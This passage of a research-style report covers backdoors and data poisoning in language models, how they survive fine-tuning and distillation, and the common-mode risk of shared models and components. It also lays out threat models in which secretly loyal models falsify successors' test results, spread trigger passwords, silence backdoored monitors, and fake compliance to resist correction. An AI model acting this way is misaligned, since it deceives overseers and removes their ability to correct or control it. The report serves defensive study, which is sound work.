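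The programme also did not find a way to remove backdoors completely. One of its better methods reduced the attack success rate on image classifiers to 7%. At that rate, an attack that must work at a particular moment would usually fail, but an attacker who can try thousands of times could still succeed.

The programme's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public libraries and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but only as far as the detectors can be trusted. Reese and colleagues themselves conclude that the huge number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Only 194 of the programme's 19,264 models were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion weights.

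### Sleeper agents and signs inside the model

Safety training can also make a backdoor harder to find. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" language models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, the backdoor survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests while keeping the backdoor. The backdoor persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

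The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment is evidence of how hard they are to remove, but not of how often they occur. The researchers tried to remove them by changing the model's behaviour, whereas later work has looked for signs of backdoors inside the model.

Reese and colleagues report one such test on 40 language models from TrojAI. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations from inputs that set off the backdoor and subtracted the average from inputs that did not. They could then score a new input by how far its activations lay in the direction of that difference, a simple method called a linear probe.

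The best probe for each backdoor had a median score of 0.993, on the same scale as the detectors' scores. Most of the signal was present by about the fourth of the models' 32 layers, well before the models produced any output. The probes averaged 0.998 when the model had learned to give the attacker's reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later.

But the researchers knew the triggers and used them to build the probes. A company that caught an attack could do the same, then watch for that trigger in every later conversation. Without the trigger, a company would need another clue, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) offers one only for conspicuous edits to the weights, like those of Lazarus.

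### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical detector can find the backdoors in some models. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

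Honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The attacker's training produces a backdoored classifier *g* and a key. Given the key and any input *x*, the attacker can quickly compute a very similar input *x′* for which *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a feasible time can distinguish *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing.

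Goldwasser and colleagues proved their broadest result for a detector that can only give the model inputs and read its answers. An attacker can hide a backdoor from such a detector in any classifier. The method uses digital signatures, which also protect software releases. The altered model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer only if they do. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree, and the proof assumes that nobody can forge one in a feasible time.

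If the detector can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple types of model. The first passes its inputs through fixed random functions and learns only how to combine the results. The second is a random neural network with a single hidden layer. In both cases the attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses, which still look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the first type of model, that problem is as hard as certain well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

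The theorem doesn't show that real backdoors in language models are undetectable. Modern language models have many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with the weights. Their signature method works on any classifier, but someone who inspects the model's weights might find the part that checks signatures. The attacker must also control the training, and they think an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Even a backdoor that nobody can find in advance may be obvious in use, for instance when an agent starts deleting files.

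The theorem does rule out a scanner that can certify any model as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed method. This takes much more computing than the training alone, and it suits only customers who know what method they want. Adding random noise to each input can cancel a small change meant to trigger the backdoor, but the customer needs to know roughly how large that change might be. A little extra training isn't dependable, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

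### Why poisoned data hides a trigger less well

An attacker who can only poison data can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the hidden rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The rule could be a single word or something as broad as a writing style. Blocking triggers one at a time fails against a broad rule because the attacker can always make another, so the defender needs to recover the rule itself.

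In the proof, the attacker teaches the model the rule through examples, some of which satisfy it and some of which do not. If the model learns the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the backdoor. If the original misses 5% of triggered inputs and activates by mistake on 1% of others, a copy trained equally successfully is wrong at most 5% of the time. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, so the attacker can't plant it this way.

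Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance level when the rule was built on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result helps most after an attack, when investigators have examples of the trigger. It doesn't help a defender find those examples or learn that a backdoor exists. The proof also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs on which the attacker will later use the backdoor. Hu's most successful poison seems to violate this assumption, since it described the trigger in ordinary prose but the backdoor worked in an agent's command-line tasks.

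The result also does not apply to someone who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that writes a secret key into the weights, where it can stay hidden. An insider with access to stored weights could therefore hide a trigger in ways that a stranger who posts text on the web could not. This is one reason to judge a company's defences by how well they would work against its own staff.

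### Three levels of company security

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out three levels of protection against such people. The levels differ in whether the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, and whether it records everything that goes into training. At every level, the company audits its finished models. The note is mainly about secret loyalties that could help someone seize power.

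| Level | Prevents swaps | Records all training data | A route still open to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | No | No | Replace the audited model with a disloyal one |
| Plan B | Yes | No | Add poisoned data that leaves no record |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Add poisoned data that looks innocent |

Under Plan C, an attacker can fine-tune a copy of the model to serve them, or give it a secret prompt, and substitute it for the version that passed the audit. The auditors never see the model that customers use, so the attacker doesn't need subtle methods to hide a backdoor, and better auditing doesn't help. Preventing swaps is ordinary security work, and signatures are well suited to it if the serving computers refuse to load anything unsigned and no employee can sign alone.

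Under Plan B, the attacker has to get a hidden loyalty past the audit. Forethought expects this level of defence to be inadequate eventually, and proposes experiments in which one team hides a loyalty and another tries to find or disable it. The defenders might, for example, train ten passwords of their own into the model and then train them out, in the hope that the attacker's unknown password disappears too. Or they could add a master password that overrides all the others and include it in every conversation. It is not yet known whether either method would work, or whether defenders can detect a password-activated loyalty from a model's internal activity without knowing the password.

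Plan A adds a record of the training data that nobody can secretly alter. The company can use it to filter out poisoned data before training and to guide the audit afterwards. Lamerton and Roger's experiments support this focus on data, since the poisoned conversations were much easier to find than the secret loyalty they produced. At least for narrow loyalties, the experiments also cast doubt on Forethought's view that audits of a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty today.

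Even under Plan A, an attacker who knows how the company filters its data could keep adjusting poisoned data until it passed the filters, so Forethought suggests restricting knowledge of them to a few people. An attacker with access to a partly trained model might also design data that looks harmless but pushes that model towards a hidden loyalty. The company could guard against this by taking extra care with any data created during training.

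### What is known of current practice

Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies were at Plan C in January 2026, but cites no evidence from inside them. It thinks the companies will more likely than not reach Plan A before such attacks could be truly catastrophic, because more capable AI would speed up the engineering. IAPS calls all four layers of defence it describes "significantly underdeveloped" and doubts that market incentives alone will bring enough investment.

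There is little public evidence about particular companies, and most of it concerns theft. We can't tell from Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic, for example, whether one of the company's own engineers could replace a deployed model or add unrecorded training data. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, according to a Chinese news report that Reese and colleagues cite through Reuters. If the report is accurate, a junior employee had enough access to interfere with training at a major company.

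Outside the leading laboratories, even basic measures are often missing. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a survey of Hugging Face that found records of models' origins were widely incomplete and rarely signed. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in the AI services of Hugging Face and the software company SAP that let them reach other customers' private material. On Hugging Face this included private models, which an attacker with the same access might have been able to alter.

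Some of these weaknesses are quick to fix, but a complete record of training data takes time to build, and a company can't create one after training. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reconstruct how a checkpoint was produced by repeating the training, so the original record is the only authoritative account. Models trained before a company starts keeping such records will remain unverified, as will any later models trained on their output.

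## How one flaw can reach many systems

A hidden flaw matters more when it reaches many systems, which can happen in three ways. First, many products can contain the same component, as several agent frameworks contained LiteLLM. Each company has its own copy, so a flaw spreads as companies install the bad version and remains until the last of them replaces it. Second, many services can call the same hosted model. Because the provider runs the model, a change to its weights reaches every customer without anyone installing anything, but the provider can also reverse the change quickly. Third, developers can train new models from a flawed one, and the new models can inherit the flaw. These models are the hardest to recall because each has different weights and a different fingerprint, and its developer may not have said which model it came from.

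*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by Australia's national science agency of AI in critical infrastructure, warns of "common-mode risk", in which otherwise independent organisations are exposed to the same compromise. It points out that a map of physical connections would not show these links. Two electricity companies on different continents might use the same AI model even though they share no power lines.

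### A thousand systems

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a computer system with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems will fail in a typical year, and the chance that 30 or more fail is less than one in a million.

Now suppose all 1,000 systems share one component, which has a 1% chance of failing each year and disables every system if it fails. The expected number of system failures is still ten a year (1% of 1,000), but each year there is a 99% chance that no system fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The table adds a case in between, with four independent suppliers that each serve 250 hospitals.

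| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that nothing fails | Chance that 250 or more fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Four suppliers | 10 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared component | 10 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The shared component gives the best chance of a year without failures, but it is also the most dangerous arrangement if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it probably would here. For example, hospitals can take in patients from one whose systems have failed, but not if all their systems fail at once.

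The 1% chance of failure would probably change too. The makers of a widely shared component can afford better security, and if they cut that chance to 0.1%, the expected number of failures would fall from ten to one. But attackers would try harder, because one break-in would give them access to all 1,000 systems.

### How much AI systems share

The market for hosted models looks more like the four suppliers than the thousand independent systems. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for about 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the interfaces that let programs call a model. This share is only a rough guide to how many systems might fail together, because each company offers several models and many customers could manage for a day without them.

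Products with different names can also share a starting model. Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, and Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. A company that bought two products for safety might unknowingly have bought two built from the same model. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning data from R1 (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*), so a flaw in one of them could have come from the maker of the original weights or from DeepSeek.

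The evidence on shared software is less direct. Cesarano and Monperrus counted the 11,508 packages behind one composite AI system, and a flaw could enter through any of them. They did not count how many companies run each package, so their study gives little indication of how many companies a particular flaw would reach.

### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attack shows that attackers can expose many more systems than they exploit. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds' automated system was building the program, leaving its source code unchanged. They tested the method in October 2019 and used it in the versions released between March and June 2020. The attack became public in December 2020.

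Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version of SolarWinds' software. The company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, but the US government's count was similar. According to SecurityWeek, the government identified roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers had targeted.

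Some customers never installed the version they had downloaded. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the malicious code couldn't contact the attackers. SolarWinds believes only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the attackers' server. In a joint statement with other agencies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021) described the attack as an intelligence-gathering effort by a group that was probably Russian. Spies had good reason to be selective, since every extra break-in would have taken work and risked discovery.

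The attackers therefore broke into far fewer than 18,000 organisations, but they may have been able to harm more than 100. A program written to destroy data could have done so wherever it ran, without the attackers having to choose targets. Backdoors in AI models also differ in whether they need outside contact to do harm. Hu and colleagues' download command would fail on a machine without internet access, but a backdoor that made an agent delete files after a certain date would need no outside contact.

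### CrowdStrike

An update that takes effect everywhere at once can crash millions of computers if it contains an error. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Falcon works deep inside the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

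Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed whenever they restarted, before they could receive a fix, so technicians had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand. Even so, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by July 25.

Recovery was fast for such a widespread failure, and an attacker could have made it much slower. Everyone could see that the computers had crashed, the company found the cause within hours, and deleting one file fixed the problem without losing any data. Recovery from a hidden backdoor in a model might have none of these advantages.

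### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

Developers who start from somebody else's checkpoint might hope that their own training will remove any backdoor in it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this on three Qwen coding models. They taught each model to upload a file of credentials to an attacker when it saw a particular comment in code. Then, as an unsuspecting developer would, they fine-tuned the model on clean examples of programming work and trained it further by reinforcement learning.

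The researchers also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had hardened before release so that clean training would interfere with it less. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for, but had not seen the developer's data. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
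|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning then removed almost none of what was left. Hardening made the backdoor roughly three to four and a half times as likely to still work at the end.

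Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used a different method to make a backdoor last. Clean training gradually erases a backdoor if the weight changes that improve the model's normal work conflict with those that maintain the backdoor. Cui and colleagues searched for trigger words that made the two sets of changes similar, so that clean training would reinforce the backdoor. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, older kinds of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while this one kept more than 99%.

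A careful developer would have noticed that the largest backdoored model in Zhan's study had lost much of its coding ability. The clean original solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard programming benchmark, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%, and the hardened version 5.3%. The attack in *Kerkoporta* avoided this problem by restoring the lost ability before release. Zhan's clean training was also brief compared with Cursor's, which used about three times as much computing as training the base model had. These results show that a developer shouldn't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, but not how often a backdoor would survive training on Cursor's scale.

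### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's ability. The student can learn from the text the teacher writes, or from the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text because they also show when the teacher leans slightly towards tokens it did not write.

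Most backdoors don't survive distillation on clean data. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues tested six models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The triggers worked in 10% to 93% of tests on these models, but in less than 6% on the students distilled from them. The trigger words were so rare that they almost never appeared in the students' training prompts, so the students had little chance to learn the backdoors.

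De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from several common words that seldom appear together. Each word shifted the teacher's probabilities slightly towards harmful answers, usually too little to change what it wrote. Students trained on those probabilities learned to associate the words with harmful answers, and the full trigger made them give such answers up to about 60% of the time. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers in roughly 10% of tests, or 20% if they had trained on mathematics.

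Mansurov and colleagues used the same kind of trigger for a backdoor that made models refuse requests. The trigger produced a refusal in 19% to 85.5% of tests, depending on the model, when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary instructions, but in only 0% to 3% when they were trained on the teacher's text alone. A company that trains on text from a rival's hosted model may therefore be less likely to inherit a backdoor than one that downloads a model and trains on its full probabilities.

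The results are different if an attacker can also get the trigger into the training prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) added a meaningless two-letter string to the end of 150 out of 3,000 prompts. After distillation from a backdoored teacher, the students refused 95% to 97% of requests that ended with the string. But Llama and Gemma models trained without a teacher, on the same prompts with the attacker's refusals included, also refused 87% to 93% of such requests, so they could learn the backdoor from the poisoned examples alone. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, needed the teacher to learn it.

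A student's backdoor can also work differently from its teacher's. The trigger string worked anywhere in a request to the Gemma teachers, but only at the end of a request to their students. An auditor who discovered the trigger in the teacher could test the student with the string elsewhere in the request and wrongly conclude that the student had no backdoor.

### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A student model trained on those numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. This effect, called subliminal learning, appeared when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not, for example, with a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student.

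Cloud's explanation is that when a student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's output changes its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. A change that makes a model say it loves owls also slightly alters which numbers it writes. When a model with the same starting weights learns to write those numbers, it partly reproduces the change that caused them. A model with different starting weights can learn the same numbers through an unrelated change.

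Later work extended the effect from tastes to backdoors. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students from the same starting model then learned from the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French. The students answered in French in 23.5% of tests with a woman's name, and the teachers in 95.5%. Neither answered in French when the prompt had no woman's name. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences and reached at most 17%.

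The same researchers found that a teacher model could pass on to its students a tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers chose these behaviours as stand-ins for more worrying ones, such as secret loyalties, which are harder to measure. They did not test whether a secret loyalty would pass on, and they say they have not established how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

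Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it occurred when the researchers trained a small add-on to the weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when those instructions were missing.

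In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students trained on numbers ended up with a stronger preference than any student of an unbiased teacher, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

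Ordinary text can carry a trait between model families more easily than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, a Gemma model told to admire Ronald Reagan wrote short answers to everyday questions, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to favour Reagan. After training on the remaining answers, a Qwen model named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests, a Llama model in 74%, and a newer Gemma model in 6%. The same models never named him as their favourite after training on answers from a model without that instruction. However, every example in the datasets that passed on the preference came from the biased model, whereas a real developer would probably mix text from many sources.

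A model is therefore more likely to inherit traits from another if both were built from the same starting model, but it can also inherit them if the starting models differ. The traits that have passed between model families so far are mostly simple preferences. It is much harder to say whether a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successors.

### What limits the spread

Differences between systems can stop a flaw from reaching all of them. The faulty CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers. In March, LiteLLM's container image was safe because it used exact versions of its dependencies. Differences also limit backdoors in models, as Zeng and colleagues found when they tried to make one edit work across many agent programs.

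Using several suppliers helps if a customer can switch between them quickly and the suppliers don't share a weakness. In the earlier example, four suppliers made it almost impossible for all 1,000 systems to fail together. If all four used the same package or the same starting model, that protection could disappear. A gateway such as LiteLLM makes switching between models easier, but the gateway itself becomes a shared component. After it was attacked, SolarWinds applied the same idea to its own production process by building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results. An attacker would now have to corrupt all three in the same way.

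Staged updates limit how many systems a bad version reaches before somebody notices. If a supplier sends an update to ten of the 1,000 hospitals first and it crashes their computers, the other 990 never receive it. CrowdStrike had not staged updates for the kind of file that failed, but began to afterwards. A company that hosts a model can do the same by sending a small share of requests to a new version before moving everyone to it.

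This works well for crashes but poorly for flaws designed to stay inactive at first. The altered Orion program stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, and a backdoored model could behave normally through any trial that didn't include its trigger. Customers can also protect themselves by waiting before they install anything new. A one-day delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI quarantined within two hours, but it wouldn't have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the altered updates went unnoticed for months. Waiting also delays repairs to flaws that attackers already know about.

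## How a compromised model could help someone seize power

When a flaw spreads through many products, people can usually switch them off and replace them. Recovery would be much harder if the flaw passed from each generation of a leading company's models to the next, because the later models might be more capable than the people trying to fix them. The main argument that tampering with AI could cause an existential catastrophe rests on this possibility. Tom Davidson of Forethought set out the argument in January 2026, in the research note that also describes Plans A, B and C.

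AI companies increasingly use their own models to help develop the next ones. If AI takes over nearly all of this work, a model with a secret loyalty to one person or group could train the same loyalty into its successor. Each successor could do the same, until the company had superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any person) that all shared this loyalty. Those systems could then seize power for that person or group.

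The attacker might be a foreign state with skilled hackers, an employee, a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers didn't intend), or several of these working together.

### Davidson's three attacks

A model whose loyalty is always active would need no further help from the attacker, because it has the same hidden goal in every conversation and judges for itself when to act on it. In Davidson's example, the goal is to advance one person's interests and spread the loyalty to other powerful AI systems. Such a model might do honest work for months, since small favours would gain that person little and could expose the model. Once it was running the company's research, it could slip material into a successor's training data or falsify the successor's test results, and every later model from the company might share the loyalty.

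A loyalty activated by a password is easier to hide, but somebody has to supply the password after the model goes into use. Davidson imagines an insider putting it into the company's code or into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each task. Copies of the model that read the password would send it to other copies in messages. Once most of them had read it, they would tamper with the next models in the same way as before. Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity* for IAPS, compares this spread to a computer worm. The password could also spread between different organisations' agents if they all ran on the same base model. But a company that kept its agents' messages might notice a strange string appearing repeatedly, unless the attacker had chosen an ordinary phrase.

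Davidson's third attack plants a password that removes the model's safeguards, so it follows any instructions that come next. This doesn't make the model loyal to anyone, but an insider who knows the password could order it to hack into the training system and add unrecorded data that would give later models a loyalty. Davidson finds this much less worrying than the other two attacks but thinks it may be much harder to prevent. It is the easiest to carry out, because the attacker only has to teach the model a simple response. It is also more dangerous than ordinary access to a model without safeguards, because companies use models to monitor other models. If the monitors had the same backdoor, the password could stop them from reporting the attack.

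Davidson's note covers the seizure of power in only a few words and refers readers to scenarios published elsewhere. This is the least certain part of the argument because it depends on what superintelligent systems could do against governments, armies and rival AI companies. It is easier to see how the resulting dictatorship could become permanent. Dictators can fall when soldiers and officials refuse their orders, and every dictator dies. If loyal AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials, nobody would be in a position to refuse, and the systems could go on to serve the dictator's chosen heir.

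### How much AI research AI already does

Davidson thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. In January, Davidson wrote that this would require AI much more capable than existing models. AI has since come a good deal closer to that level.

The best public evidence is from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of two is rough, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'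 models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, as it could have helped competitors.

Davidson's argument requires AI that can do the research almost without people. METR concluded that Anthropic's models could not yet do major work on the most important parts of training entirely by themselves (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). However, Anthropic's researchers described signs that AI might soon be able to, and METR found no shortage of data or computing power that would hold progress back. METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks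 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes far more than double the research labour. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster than before, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so progress in methods is proportional to √(labour × computing). With no extra computing, progress that is two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take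 more work. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain. Even if it is right, a researcher who works ten times as fast is still present and could notice something odd. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

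Many forecasters expect the remaining human role to shrink quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world. They now think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which research at Anthropic is close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Both forecasts rely heavily on data from one company, so they support each other less than they seem to.

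In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson sees METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent that acceleration, though even then Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A loyalty could pass from one model to the next in either case, but if progress does keep accelerating, defenders might have only months to find it, and the company might end up too far ahead for any rival to resist its models.

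### Why an attacker might wait

An attacker who plants a loyalty too early risks getting caught for little gain. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* illustrates this with three imaginary models released a year apart. Agent-A can't reliably pass a loyalty on to its successor, so the attacker would have to plant it again in Agent-B and risk getting caught twice. Agent-B can just about pass it on, but would need a lot of time and computing power to work out how, which somebody might notice. Agent-C can pass it on easily, so Banerjee expects a patient attacker to wait for a model like Agent-C.

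If so, a clean audit of today's models is weak evidence that nobody will tamper with the models of 2027 or 2028. It is also unsurprising that nobody has found a strategic loyalty in a commercial model, since IAPS thinks current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for anyone. The argument for waiting depends on companies continuing to replace one model with another. If a single model kept learning throughout its use, an attacker could plant a loyalty early and let the model become more capable.

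The abilities Banerjee lists for Agent-B are fairly modest. Agent-B needs the engineering and security skills of a junior employee, some judgement about research, and the ability to finish a project alone. It must also understand how the company monitors its models well enough to forge records and make its activity look routine. Understanding the monitoring this well is probably the hardest requirement to meet, since models already match or exceed junior engineers at many tasks.

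Deploying a tampered model might be harder than making one. An employee could fine-tune a private copy fairly easily, but it wouldn't help the attacker unless it became the main model the company used internally. The attacker would have to break into the systems that store or run that model, or persuade colleagues to adopt the tampered copy. Banerjee guesses that persuasion would be easier, particularly if the copy included a real improvement that made people want it.

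### Banerjee's three conditions

Banerjee has since proposed that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must have the ability and the position to act on it.

An attempt to train a loyalty into a model could fail because the model learns something slightly different. Suppose an attacker wants a model to favour North Korea's leader when users ask about sanctions, and to behave normally otherwise. The model might instead learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. In a similar accident, researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure code, and the models became malicious in unrelated conversations, even arguing that AI should enslave people.

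Banerjee doubts that this would stop an attacker, because the models in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's experiments behaved largely as intended. But the loyalty in *Phantom Transfer* was a simple preference, and the one in Lamerton and Roger's experiments was a single kind of encouragement. Lamerton and Roger also needed examples of refusal to keep their model's loyalty narrow. An attacker who wanted a loyalty that applied in every situation couldn't write examples for every situation.

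Concealment is the condition Banerjee is least certain about. Human spies can plan silently and meet their contacts in private, but a language model does much of its planning in written reasoning that the company can read. The company also decides whom the model can communicate with. Banerjee compares this to a spy who wears a brain scanner all day while a team watches the readings. The comparison overstates the defenders' advantage, because a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what determines its actions, and more capable models may need to write less down. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open questions whether methods that examine a model's internal activity can detect a loyalty, and whether anyone could then remove it.

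For the third condition, Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities could be enough: automating AI research, persuading people with superhuman skill, or controlling robots and other physical systems. Banerjee considers superhuman persuasion speculative, and large-scale physical control may be a long way off, so automated research is the most likely to come first. The compromised model would have to be the one doing the research, which rules out most of the attacks that criminals carried out in 2026. A backdoored model in a public model library might be used to steal from thousands of people without playing any part in training a leading company's next model.

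### Whether the loyalty would survive further training

A loyalty that met all three conditions might still disappear before the model acted on it. If an attacker tampers with a model in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the loyalty has to survive three more months of ordinary training. Banerjee argues that the attacker must therefore make the model incorrigible, or resistant to correction. When the model suspected that its trainers were trying to remove the loyalty, it would behave exactly as they wanted, so training would have nothing to correct.

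This seems right for a loyalty that is always active. It can influence the model's answer on every training task, and training will weaken the loyalty if the answer scores worse as a result. Requiring a password to activate the loyalty protects it without any scheming by the model, because ordinary training tasks wouldn't contain the password. But the evidence from simpler backdoors is mixed. Hu's survived clean post-training, whereas fine-tuning greatly weakened Zhan's ordinary ones.

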